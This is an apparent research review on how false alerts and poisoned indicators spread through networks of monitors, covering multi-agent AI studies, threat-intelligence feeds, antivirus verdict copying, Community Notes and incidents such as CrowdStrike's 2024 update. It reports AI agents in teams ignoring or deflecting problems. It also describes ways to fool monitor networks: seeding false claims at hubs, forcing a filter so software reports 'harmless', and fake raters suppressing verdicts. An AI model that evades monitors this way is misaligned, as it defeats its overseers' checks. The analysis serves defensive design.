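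Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so these figures can't show how often agents catch errors and go on to succeed. A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the researchers have not yet compared it with human annotators following the same instructions. In the 88 runs where a person had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the error's origin within one step of it 59% of the time. Some disagreement is natural because an error's origin and the decisive mistake are slightly different things.

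A team can also do worse because each agent leaves the checking to the others. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in two business settings. The teams met more of the business goals but acted less in line with what their developers wanted.

A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), attributes much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than agents working alone and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual critique didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

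The agents were cooperative and had each received alignment training, so no attacker was trying to exploit the gap. The result still suggests that ten monitors with a general duty to check alerts could check less than one monitor with a specific duty. A network could assign every alert to a named member. But if that member's decision were final, it would be a hub, and in Xie and colleagues' tests a false claim spread furthest when it started at a hub. It would be safer to make that member responsible for checking the alert and let any other member challenge the result.

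### False reports at the point of entry

Errors can also come from outside. Many companies collect warnings from social media and security blogs, and use a classifier to select the posts about security. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) had ChatGPT rewrite real security posts so that they kept the style but lost the security content. For example, "Remote Code Execution (RCE) Vulnerability" became "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE) Module", with an imitation vulnerability number.

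| Classifier | Fake posts accepted | Fakes based on longer threat reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised neural network | 97% | 96% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 69% |

The researchers refined their instructions until the fakes deceived the specialised classifier, which partly explains its 97%. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but GPT-5-mini, which Shafee and colleagues added in January 2026, did only somewhat better. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading models of late 2026, which might well reject most of these fakes.

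Better classification would not solve the main problem, though. The classifiers' task was to identify posts about security, so even a perfect one would let through a report of an invented vulnerability. Deciding whether the report is true takes evidence from outside the text.

Repetition is a separate weakness. Shafee and colleagues produced ten rewordings of each of about 11,000 genuine security posts, and the specialised classifier accepted 88% of the rewordings. A single report can therefore look to an analyst like several sightings.

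They also retrained the specialised classifier on fake posts that had got past both it and human reviewers, labelling them as genuine security posts. Its F1 score, which combines missed posts and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 after 500 fakes and 0.90 after 4,500. It fell to 0.57 after 9,402, when nearly half of the examples labelled as security posts were fake. An attacker would need to get thousands of fakes into the training data to do this much damage. The three reviewers knew the posts were fake and judged only whether they looked like security posts, so real analysts might have stopped more of them.

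### Provenance, rechecking and quarantine

Xie and colleagues tested a defence that combines all three of these. Software between the agents splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims and their sources. It lets through claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The software has three settings for the remaining claims, which are uncertain. The fastest labels them as unverified and passes them on, the middle one checks only those from influential agents such as hubs, and the strict one checks them all.

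The table gives averages over three frameworks and all the attacks. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of cost.

| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Usable results free of it | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Claim record, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
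| Claim record, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Claim record, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| Guard that screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Guard that controls which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

The two guards stopped many false claims but usually stopped the work as well. The claim record did much better, and its fastest setting provided most of the benefit. However, that setting performed below its average in LangGraph when the attacker cited company policy, protecting only 58% of results.

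Quarantine was essential to the defence. With no defence, 2% of results were free of the false claim. When the researchers kept the screening but turned off quarantine, 3% were, and the system used almost five times as many tokens. Without the screening step, 14% of results were clean, and without splitting messages into claims, 40% were, with large differences between runs.

Xie and colleagues did not test the defence with only the record of sources removed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the record contributed. They checked uncertain claims with GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base they had built themselves, but a monitoring network has no such reference for a new attack. The attackers in the experiment also didn't adapt to the defence. The record would be an obvious target for attackers who did, because a false claim that gets confirmed would make the software block true claims that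 contradict it.

The other evidence for provenance rests on judgement. Wang and colleagues' annotator considered provenance the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 failed runs, mostly cases where an agent had invented a fact. The annotator also judged that an independent checker reading the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 70 runs, and that rechecking beliefs against the outside world could have done so in 41. Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place. Li and colleagues propose that agents store every belief with its evidence and source, and that a "Cognitive Firewall" reject or limit poorly supported changes. This is a sensible design for the three monitors with their shared notes because it would show that both notes rest on one misreading, though it would not show that the misreading was wrong.

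Two experiments by Yu and colleagues give some support for rechecking at selected points. In the first, they disabled one agent's function and let a repair method restore the original instructions of a single agent. Using the response factors to choose that agent raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of an undamaged group. In the second, they gave retrieved documents to just one agent, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 points compared with using no documents and increased token use by 16%. The second test contained no planted errors, so it shows that well-placed evidence helps, but not that it removes a false claim.

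Rolling a system back to an earlier state fixes only some failures. The annotator judged that restoring an agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, task description or stopping rule that the restored agent would have followed again. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting its memory would have left the account with the wrong name. Similarly, if a monitor blocks an account on a false alert, the block has to be reversed as well as the alert removed from the monitor's memory.

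### How monitors differ from agents that share a task

Agents that share a task have to build on one another's work. A programmer agent, for example, can't start until it accepts a description of what to build. Monitors that vote privately don't depend on each other in this way, which removes the main path by which Xie and colleagues' false notice spread. The rates near 100% are therefore probably too high for such a vote.

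These experiments are a better guide to shared detection rules, indicators and case notes, which a monitor takes as premises in much the same way. They may also apply inside a single member. A company might build its monitor as a small team like the ones tested, with one agent sorting alerts, another investigating and a third writing the verdict. The other nine companies would then see the team's confident verdict but not the steps behind it.

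The small size of these groups is harder to account for. Most had no more than five agents, so a false claim can reach every agent in a few messages. Agents in a network of hundreds would have more time to react, but they would also have more neighbours repeating the same claim.

The software that runs the agents can also introduce errors that no agent made. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent and the software had then printed a final answer that none of the agents had given. Similarly, if a monitor's software reports "harmless" whenever its model fails to respond, the network would receive a verdict that the model never reached. An attacker might trigger this deliberately by writing text into the log that the filter refuses to process. If the software reported "no verdict" instead, the other monitors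 could leave that vote out of the count.

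## Measurements of threat-intelligence sharing in use

Security companies exchange warnings, which lets researchers measure how a network of separate monitors behaves when people rely on it. Unlike simulations, these measurements don't depend on simplified attackers or assumed error rates. Their main weakness is that vendors keep their methods private, so researchers can see that two vendors agree but often have to guess why.

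### From a suspicious file to a blocked domain

The exchange often begins when someone uploads a suspicious file to a security vendor or to VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus scanners on each file and shows their verdicts. A vendor may then run the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. If the program contacts a web domain, the vendor can extract the domain as an indicator and publish it in a feed, a list that other companies download regularly. Firewalls and the services that look up web addresses load these feeds and block what they list. The domain's registrar may also suspend it, which stops it from working for everyone.

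Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, tracked harmless programs along this chain. The programs imitated a keylogger, which records what a user types, so that vendors would find them suspicious. Each time a program ran, it contacted a web address containing a code that identified the run and the machine, and it saved a copy of itself that carried the same history. If another vendor ran the copy, the address it contacted showed where the copy had come from. The researchers could also tell when a vendor had looked up an address without running anything.

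In the main experiment, researchers uploaded one program to each of 30 vendors. They then ran two variations of the experiment, using nine web domains in all.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| A vendor runs the program | 20 of 30 programs, almost always within 30 minutes |
| The program reaches other vendors | About one submission in six |
| Lookup services block the domain | After one hour to two days, where it happened |
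| The registrar suspends the domain | After 8 to 11 days, in six of nine cases |

All nine domains ended up blocked or suspended somewhere. They belonged to the researchers and had never harmed anyone, so the experiment also shows how far a false indicator can spread. An attacker could write a similar program that contacts a competitor's domain. Large, well-known sites are probably safe from this because many vendors keep lists of domains they never block. The researchers' domains had never been registered before, so the result applies best to new and little-known services.

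Domains could be blocked with little agreement among scanners. On average, 27.5 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the program, but only about three flagged the web address and one flagged the domain. Galloway and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of scanners that flagged an address and whether anyone blocked it, but with only nine domains, they could easily have missed a real one. In the case they traced most closely, the registrar said it had suspended the domain because it was on one particular blocklist.

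The study covered only free services. Paid sandboxes usually keep customers' files private, so they probably share less.

### What a hub does to a false indicator

Four of the vendors acted as hubs, collecting and redistributing material. A program uploaded to the busiest hub later ran at 37 other places that the researchers classed as separate vendors. Most antivirus vendors and sandboxes received much more than they shared.

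A false indicator that enters at an ordinary vendor will often stay there, while one that enters at a hub may reach dozens of companies. A hub is also the best place to issue a correction, but its effect depends on the type of feed. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two types. A snapshot feed gives the full current list, so if the hub deletes an entry, it disappears from every subscriber's next download. An event feed lists only new discoveries, without expiry dates, so each subscriber decides how long to keep an entry, commonly 30 days. A subscriber may therefore keep blocking a harmless address for a month after the hub has noticed the mistake.

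Feeds of file fingerprints can be worse. In those that Li and colleagues studied, vendors never removed entries, because a malicious file doesn't become harmless later. That reasoning doesn't apply to a harmless file added by mistake, which would also stay in the feed.

Vendors that republish a hub's indicators hold copies the hub can't delete. Vendors were still looking up the researchers' domains weeks after the programs first contacted those domains, and in extreme cases a domain drew over 100 lookups a day during its first week. The domains were also shared much more widely than the programs they came from. A company that receives a domain without the program can't repeat the analysis, so it has to trust the sender or investigate from scratch.

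Some of the sharing was circular. In one case, a hub shared a copy of a program with another vendor, then received a copy back from that vendor and ran it. Galloway and colleagues found that vendors often lose track of which file produced which. A hub could then receive its own indicator by another route and mistake it for independent confirmation, so the researchers recommend that vendors use provenance records when they judge files.

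Delays in sharing varied from about an hour at one hub to about two days at an antivirus vendor that supplied another hub. Because of these delays, blocking or suspending a domain took up to 20% longer. A vendor can gain from waiting because its own customers have the information to themselves for longer. If a warning is false, the delay also gives a hub time to delete it before slower vendors pass it on.

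Attackers can also exploit the chain without sending any false report. Some malware carries a public list of network addresses used by sandboxes and does nothing when it runs at one of them. A search of 90 days of VirusTotal uploads found 874 files containing at least one of three sandbox addresses from the experiment. Galloway and colleagues estimated that such evasion could cut the number of vendors receiving an indicator by a quarter, even though it rarely gets past the hubs completely. Vendors further down the chain would see no warning and might take that as a good sign.

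### Harmless files with a false label

Two antivirus companies have tested whether their rivals copy verdicts. In the better-known test, Kaspersky, a Russian company, flagged ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous, according to a Kaspersky presentation from January 2010. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, quotes this from a Reuters report. The Reuters report also included allegations by former employees that Kaspersky later sabotaged its rivals, which Kaspersky denied.

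Accounts differ on who ran the test. Reuters wrote that a German computer magazine had created the files. Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, a joint post by researchers at Kaspersky and its competitor ESET, describes the test as Kaspersky's own experiment.

The other test came from Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and had said they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them, and a week later half of the products did. Dr.Web had never flagged the files, so in this test the error seems to have started with ordinary false alarms and then spread.

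Both accounts come from companies criticising their competitors, and neither includes data that an outsider could check. Sharov mentions only two files. The seven immediate false alarms suggest that some scanners flag modified files independently, so copying needn't explain every later detection. Still, it is hard to see why so many products changed their verdicts on an unchanged, harmless file within a week unless something outside the file influenced them. The tests are more than a decade old and are better evidence that copying can happen than of how common it is now.

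Vendors can have a good reason to copy each other's verdicts. They receive millions of new samples a month, and an analyst may need hours to examine one. Accepting a respected competitor's verdict on a file frees time for files that nobody has examined. But other vendors can't tell whether a verdict came from hours of analysis or a glance at VirusTotal.

Product tests can also encourage vendors to copy each other's detections. According to Securelist, false detections bias comparative tests because some testers treat a file as malicious if enough scanners flag it. A vendor that correctly doesn't flag a harmless file then loses points. A network of AI monitors would create the same incentive if monitors gained reputation by agreeing with the majority.

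### Whether agreement means copying

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files every day for over a year and recorded the verdicts of 65 scanners. Sixteen of the scanners fell into five groups whose members had almost identical verdict histories. In the largest group, any two of the six scanners matched nearly perfectly on about 98% of the files.

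Business ties explain some of the groups. AVG and Avast had merged, and ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine, the part of a scanner that detects malware. But one group combined scanners from Microsoft and McAfee, which were separate companies. *MalDICT* (2023) identified 11 products that use the BitDefender engine to some degree. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that assigns malware to families, therefore counts matching answers from related products as a single vote. It can do this only for known relationships, and the paper describes the other causes of correlation as poorly understood.

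Zhu and colleagues also measured influence, counting a scanner as influenced if it changed its verdict within seven days of another scanner making the same change. A few scanners, including F-Secure, tended to follow many others. They may have been copying, but the researchers point out that two scanners may also react to the same outside blocklist at different speeds. In a smaller test on Android apps, several of the followers became leaders. A network that discounted every verdict from members it had labelled as copiers could therefore misjudge them on another kind of case.

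Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, questioned whether copying is the main cause of agreement between antivirus scanners. They analysed 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016, covering 93 scanners. Their method gives each scanner a weight and predicts how often two scanners agree by multiplying their weights. It then fits further sets of weights to the remaining agreement until a new set adds almost nothing. They took the agreement captured by all the sets to represent direct links, such as copying, licensing and common ownership. This was 61% of the agreement on whether files were malicious, which left about 40% that direct links couldn't explain.

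This is a useful warning against treating all agreement as copying, but the 61% figure could overstate copying and doesn't separate it from licensing. The method measures how often scanners agree, including when they are all correct. If every scanner independently recognises an obvious piece of malware, a single set of weights could reproduce that agreement well, and the method would count it as a direct link. When Joyce and colleagues analysed each month separately, the explained share averaged 74% and grew over the decade. They suggest that growing exchange of threat intelligence may be the reason. Relationships between scanners also changed quickly, so a list of which ones tend to agree may soon be out of date.

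Scanners can also make the same mistake without any contact with each other. In one variation, Galloway and colleagues packed WinRAR, a popular program for compressing files. Packing compresses and encrypts a program so that its contents are hidden until it runs. Between 31 and 40 of 72 scanners flagged the packed program as malicious, compared with 31 to 35 for the imitation keylogger. Malware authors often pack their programs, so many scanners seem to treat packing itself as a sign of malware.

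Zhu and colleagues saw the same thing with harmless programs whose code they had deliberately made hard to read. About three-quarters of the scanners raised false alarms on these programs, but almost none did on a separate set of harmless programs left readable. Four of the scanners that other researchers had picked as especially trustworthy did badly on the hard-to-read programs. Weighting scanners by trust would make this error worse if those four had earned good records on ordinary files. AI monitors could easily develop similar biases, such as distrusting any agent that encrypts its messages.

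These errors also matter because people use VirusTotal verdicts to train other detectors. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 115 research papers that relied on the service, and 50 of them counted a file as malicious if one scanner flagged it. Under that rule, 42% of the files in the year-long study changed label at some point. Requiring two scanners cut this to 3%. The two-scanner rule is better, but a stable label can still be wrong, and two products with the same engine can supply both flags.

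The daily scans also show that rescanning a file is a weaker check than it seems, because more than half of the changes in verdict reversed the next day, and about 15% of all changes occurred without any change in the scanner's version or update date. *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated this type of measurement on a much larger scale. Galloway and colleagues cite that work when they warn that vendors who reshare verdicts can create an "illusion of consensus".

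### Indicators with a single witness

Scanners on VirusTotal may agree too often, but most threat feeds hardly overlap. Li and colleagues compared 47 feeds of suspicious network addresses from December 2017 to July 2018. They grouped the feeds by the kind of activity reported and counted how many addresses appeared in only one feed in each group.

| Reported activity | Addresses found in only one feed |
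|---|---|
| Scanning for weaknesses | 73% |
| Guessing passwords | 88% |
| Malware, botnets, exploits and spam | Over 97% |

Commercial feeds also overlap little. Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds* reports a study that found two commercial feeds each had less than 1% of their indicators in common with any of the free feeds examined. *Commercial threat intelligence*, which seems to summarise the same research, reports that two leading vendors had only 4% of their indicators in common, even for attackers that both were tracking.

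Because the feeds overlap little, each one adds coverage, but a report in one often cannot be confirmed by another. A company that required two feeds to agree would discard 73% of the addresses in the best case and nearly all of them in the worst. A false indicator from a corrupted member also would not stand out for having only one source, because most true indicators have only one too.

Even the rare overlaps between feeds are hard to interpret. About 93% of the addresses in one small feed also appeared in a much larger one, which had listed 88% of the shared addresses first. The small feed may have copied the larger one, or the larger one may have detected the same attackers sooner.

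Some errors were obvious without a second source to confirm them. Li and colleagues found that 33 of the 47 feeds listed at least one address that couldn't be reached over the internet at the time. Twelve feeds listed addresses reserved for uses such as private networks, which should never appear as the source of an attack. Twenty-one listed addresses belonging to some of the world's most popular websites. One paid feed listed 3,489 addresses of companies that deliver content for many unrelated sites, so blocking them would have cut off harmless sites. Mistakes like these can happen without an attacker. A network of monitors could catch many of them by checking each indicator against a list of things it should never block, but this check would not stop an attacker who targets a small company.

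Security scanners for AI agent add-ons also overlap little in what they flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on about 67,000 skills, add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, from the public registry ClawHub. At least one scanner flagged 53% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.7%. Of the flagged skills, 82% had a warning from only one scanner. The registry would therefore remove more than half of its skills if it blocked every skill with at least one warning, but less than 1% if it required warnings from all three scanners.

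The scanners disagreed partly because they looked for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, while another scanner, SkillSpector, flagged 7%. Antivirus engines are good at finding malware in the code that comes with a skill, so a majority vote could discard a correct warning that only VirusTotal had raised.

### Scores that fade with age

When an indicator has no second witness, a network can fall back on who sent it and how old it is. MISP, a free platform that companies and governments use to exchange indicators, offers scores of this kind. Each indicator starts with a base score from 0 to 100, calculated from labels that can include a rating of the source's reliability. The score then falls with time:

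score = base × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ)).

Here t is the time since the indicator was added or last seen, τ is the time at which the score reaches zero, and δ controls how fast the score falls at first. An organisation chooses τ and δ for each kind of indicator, along with a cut-off score below which it treats the indicator as expired. Network addresses should expire fairly quickly, because an attacker may give one up and an innocent customer may receive it next.

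Suppose τ is 120 days, δ is 2 and the cut-off is 30. An indicator with a base score of 80 from a trusted source expires after 47 days, and one with a base score of 40 from a doubtful source expires after 7.5 days. The source's rating limits how long a false indicator from a doubtful source can do damage, but both indicators are active on the first day, when a wrongful block may matter most.

In this scheme, a person assigns each source's reliability rating. The rating doesn't fall automatically when the source's indicators prove false, whereas the intrusion detection networks that send test messages lower a member's trust automatically. If an attacker took over a well-regarded member, the member would keep its high base score until someone changed the rating.

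Sightings are another weak point, because t returns to zero whenever a member reports seeing an indicator again. In the example, one false sighting a month would keep the trusted source's indicator active indefinitely, and one a week would do the same for the doubtful source's. An organisation can prevent this by accepting sightings only from members it trusts. MISP also supplies warning lists of popular websites and other common false alarms, which would catch some of the errors that Li and colleagues found.

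No published experiment seems to have tested MISP's scores against members that deliberately share false indicators or false sightings. The scoring formula was designed to remove stale information and is a sensible way to do so, but relying on it as a defence against poisoning would be risky.

### Requiring agreement between opponents

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is one of the largest deployed systems that weight people's reports by their record. Contributors write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X looks for notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, because a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide.

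The basic model predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note).

The first term, μ, is the average rating overall, and i(rater) is how generous the rater tends to be. The product at the end represents viewpoint, and is positive if the rater and the note lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite directions. The system estimates these viewpoints from past ratings. The remaining term, i(note), is the support that viewpoint doesn't explain. In X's published version of the rules, a note generally appears when i(note) reaches 0.4.

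As a simplified example, suppose two camps of 50 raters have viewpoints of −1 and +1, all raters are equally generous, and the overall average is 0.3. Then i(note) is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.3, so a note needs a midpoint of at least 0.7 to appear. If 80% of each camp find a note helpful, the midpoint is 0.8 and the note appears. If everyone in one camp finds it helpful but only 10% of the other camp do, the midpoint is 0.55 and it doesn't appear. Adding a thousand fake raters to the first camp wouldn't change the midpoint, because that camp's average is already as high as it can go.

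An attacker does better by joining the other camp. To suppress the note that 80% of each camp likes, 17 fake raters could build a record of rating like one camp and then all rate the note unhelpful. That camp's average would fall to 0.6, and the midpoint would drop just below 0.7. The fakes would make up about 15% of all raters. Publishing a bad note is harder. If 90% of one camp and 10% of the other like it, the attacker needs 40 fakes in the camp that mostly dislikes it.

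Simulations have given similar results. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran X's algorithm on simulated raters and found that a hostile minority of 5% to 20% could suppress helpful notes it targeted. Even without an attack, the algorithm withheld a substantial share of helpful notes. Because the raters were simulated, the study can't show how often such attacks have happened on X, where contributors also have to verify a phone number. It suggests that requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree protects better against false notes than against the suppression of true ones.

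For monitors, the two camps might be those that share a model and those that don't. If seven of ten monitors run on the same model, the rule would keep that model's mistakes from blocking an agent unless enough of the other three monitors agreed. The network could use past verdicts to learn which monitors tend to err together, without asking suppliers which models they use. But X has a huge number of ratings, and ten monitors may disagree on too few cases to reveal a stable pattern.

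The small camp would also have a lot of power. Under the same simplified rule, suppose all seven monitors with the common model and one of the other three correctly vote "harmful", while an attacker controls the remaining two. The midpoint is then 0.67 and the agent is not blocked, although eight of the ten monitors voted to block it.

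## Incidents in which one bad update or listing reached many systems

A shared detection rule can do widespread damage without any attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company later published a detailed investigation, so this failure is better documented publicly than most.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

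CrowdStrike's customers run its program Falcon to detect attacks on their computers. CrowdStrike sends new versions of Falcon, which include the program's AI models, to its own staff first, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. This staged release helps reveal faults before an update spreads further. Falcon also loads small files of attack patterns, which change several times a day, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). These files had no staged release. The faulty update was one of them, so the AI models had no part in the failure.

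CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company added a feature to Falcon that watches how Windows programs pass messages to one another. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information that a pattern could examine, but Falcon supplied only 20. Any pattern that examined the 21st made Falcon read past the end of its data. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

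Several checks missed the mismatch because none of them made Falcon read the 21st item. The 12 automated test cases used a wildcard, which accepts any value, for that item. So did the pattern files that CrowdStrike released in March and April, which worked. The July file was the first to use a specific value there. A validation program examined it before release, but the program was based on the faulty definition and the assumption that all 21 items would be available, and nobody ran the new patterns in Falcon itself.

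CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) lists the reasons for releasing the file: the tests in March, trust in the validation program, and the success of the earlier files. But the earlier files had succeeded only in cases that could not have revealed the fault. Trust weighting has the same weakness, because a monitor can build a good record on cases that would not reveal its faults.

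CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of disabled computers at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute over the 78 minutes. The disruption was wide because many of these computers belonged to organisations that run critical services. Computers that were switched off or offline during that time were not affected.

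Withdrawing the file did not fix most computers that had already crashed. They restarted, loaded the faulty file from their own disks and crashed again. Some ran long enough to download the corrected version, and CrowdStrike advised customers to connect computers by cable to make this more likely. On the others, someone had to remove the file by hand, and might need a recovery key first if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods three days after the crash.

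By 24 July, the number of Windows computers running Falcon was back to more than 97% of its level before the update. By 29 July it was about 99%, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still down on 24 July was probably well above 3%. Criminals circulated fake repair manuals and fake Falcon updates that contained malware. A network of monitors would need a way to prove that a correction is genuine, because its members would be under pressure to install it quickly.

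### McAfee's update of April 2010

CrowdStrike's file crashed computers because of a programming error. An update to McAfee's virus signatures, released on 21 April 2010, did similar damage because it wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run, as a virus. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government alert, identified the affected systems as Windows XP with Service Pack 3.

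McAfee had tested the list, but a recent change to its test environment let the error through, as AFP reported in *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010). The tests did not cover the combination of Service Pack 3 and version 8.7 of McAfee's business product, according to Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*. In the blog post *Follow-up*, Jason (2010), an affected customer, relays a McAfee engineer's explanation that a colleague had changed the tests to match a government client's systems and nobody had changed them back.

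The list went out at 6 a.m. Pacific time. Many companies used a McAfee tool that sends updates to all their computers at once, which seems to have spread the error faster. McAfee first estimated that the error had affected less than half of one percent of customers, but the damage was very uneven. A Swedish telephone company reportedly lost the use of 17,000 machines. Prince (2010) reported in *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without serious injuries.

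McAfee removed the faulty list from its download servers and issued a corrected one the same day. According to Jason's notes, the company could not quickly recall every copy, because other servers also held the list.

Recovery was slow for the same reason as in the CrowdStrike incident. The affected computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connection, so the tool that had delivered the faulty list couldn't deliver the fix. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, describes repairs made at each machine, although one administrator restored some remotely where svchost.exe was still in place. Another reader faced having to visit 1,000 computers with a USB stick.

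### Google's list of harmful sites, January 2009

Google shows a warning beside search results that lead to harmful websites. On 31 January 2009, an employee updating its list of such sites accidentally entered "/", which matches every web address, so Google put the warning beside every search result. Apparently nothing had tested whether an entry was too broad. Martin (2009) reports in *Google confesses to human error* that the company promised better checks on the file afterwards.

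According to Google's statement, reprinted by The Next Web (2009), the company sent such updates out in stages, so the warnings began to appear between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. On-call engineers found the error and restored the old list, and the warnings began to disappear between 7:10 and 7:25. Any one user saw them for about 40 minutes.

Google staggered the update, but too quickly to limit the harm. The bad entry reached everyone in 13 minutes, while the first users waited about 43 minutes for the correction. To contain the error, Google would have had to pause after the first group for longer than it took to notice the problem.

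The warnings came from Google's servers, so restoring the list there removed them without any work on users' computers. A hub that held all of a network's blocks could lift them the same way.

### The doctored files of 2012 and 2013

In the next case, unknown people caused the false alarms deliberately. They altered harmless programs to make them look malicious and uploaded them anonymously to VirusTotal, where antivirus companies collect samples. The companies' automated systems wrote detections for the altered files, and some of these detections also matched the original programs. In November 2012, Kaspersky's antivirus wrongly flagged files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the game service Steam.

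Microsoft has published the most about its part in this. Jia and Batchelder (2013) report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that hundreds of altered files arrived one day in March 2013. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility. These detections affected hundreds of thousands of customers. The altered files passed Microsoft's checks because its software took them for disguised malware and produced the detections automatically.

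The exchange between vendors made the files look more convincing. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes how many vendors passed them on and added their own detections. Two of the files ended up in the test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. Krebs on Security reported that vendors also adopted false labels in tests by Kaspersky and Dr.Web.

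Microsoft corrected its three false detections within eight hours, but from late April about 2,000 more files arrived. These were mostly junk, though one nearly caused another false detection. To end the problem, Microsoft had to change what it accepted as evidence. It stopped counting other vendors' detections of a file, adopted a more exact type of file fingerprint, and wanted a provenance rule under which vendors who shared samples would attest to where they had got them. AVG, another antivirus company, told Reuters that it had received waves of such files for about four years, and that they stopped after it set up filters and improved its detection.

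In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly tricking rivals into false alarms for more than ten years, partly because co-founder Eugene Kaspersky thought the rivals were copying its work. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation "meritless and simply false" and pointed out that it had been a victim itself. Two weeks later Reuters asked about emails that seemed to support the story, and Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that they might not be legitimate.

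Nobody has established who was responsible. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case, and an executive at Avast, another target, suspected that malware writers had done it for fun. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's malware research, told his staff not to look for the culprit, because the real problem was that the industry's systems relied on trust. That was probably the right priority, since the repairs would have been the same whoever sent the files.

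### False complaints since 2024

Tor is a network of volunteers' computers, called relays, that hides who is visiting a website. In October 2024 an attacker, without joining an exchange or uploading a file, sent large numbers of probes with forged sender addresses so that they appeared to come from Tor relays. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post by the Tor Project, reports that security services detected the probes and automatically complained to the companies hosting the relays, some of which suspended or blocked them. One service, WatchDogCyberDefense, sent many of the complaints, according to SecurityWeek.

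These services were acting as monitors, and the attacker fooled them. Each had really received a suspicious probe, so a record of who reported what would have made the complaints look like independent sightings, even though one attacker had caused them all. Investigators traced the source and had it shut down on 7 November, 18 days after the first complaints to Tor's central servers. Only a few relays went offline, and Tor's users noticed nothing, but operators still had to persuade hosting companies to restore their accounts. Some operators later reported that forged probes were still arriving.

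A false or doubtful complaint can also come from people. In 2025 a French group demanded that AdGuard, which runs a service for looking up web addresses, block the web archive archive.today for refusing to remove illegal material. AdGuard blocked the site, and its technical chief gave the refusal as the reason, as quoted in the forum thread *Adguard DNS is blocking archive.today due to legal requests from the EU*. AdGuard examined the complaint carefully, but only after blocking the site. Its *Behind the complaints* describes its suspicions. The group's website was new, and its supporting documents were notarised screenshots, not court orders. CyberInsider reported that the documents dated from August 2025, although the group said it had been pursuing the matter since 2023.

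The closest case to an AI monitor passing on a false alert is from December 2024. BrandShield, which uses AI to find misuse of brands, reported a page on the video game site itch.io that it believed was imitating a game by the toymaker Funko. The site's founder, Leaf Corcoran, says it was a fan page and that BrandShield exaggerated by reporting "fraud and phishing". Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) gives both sides.

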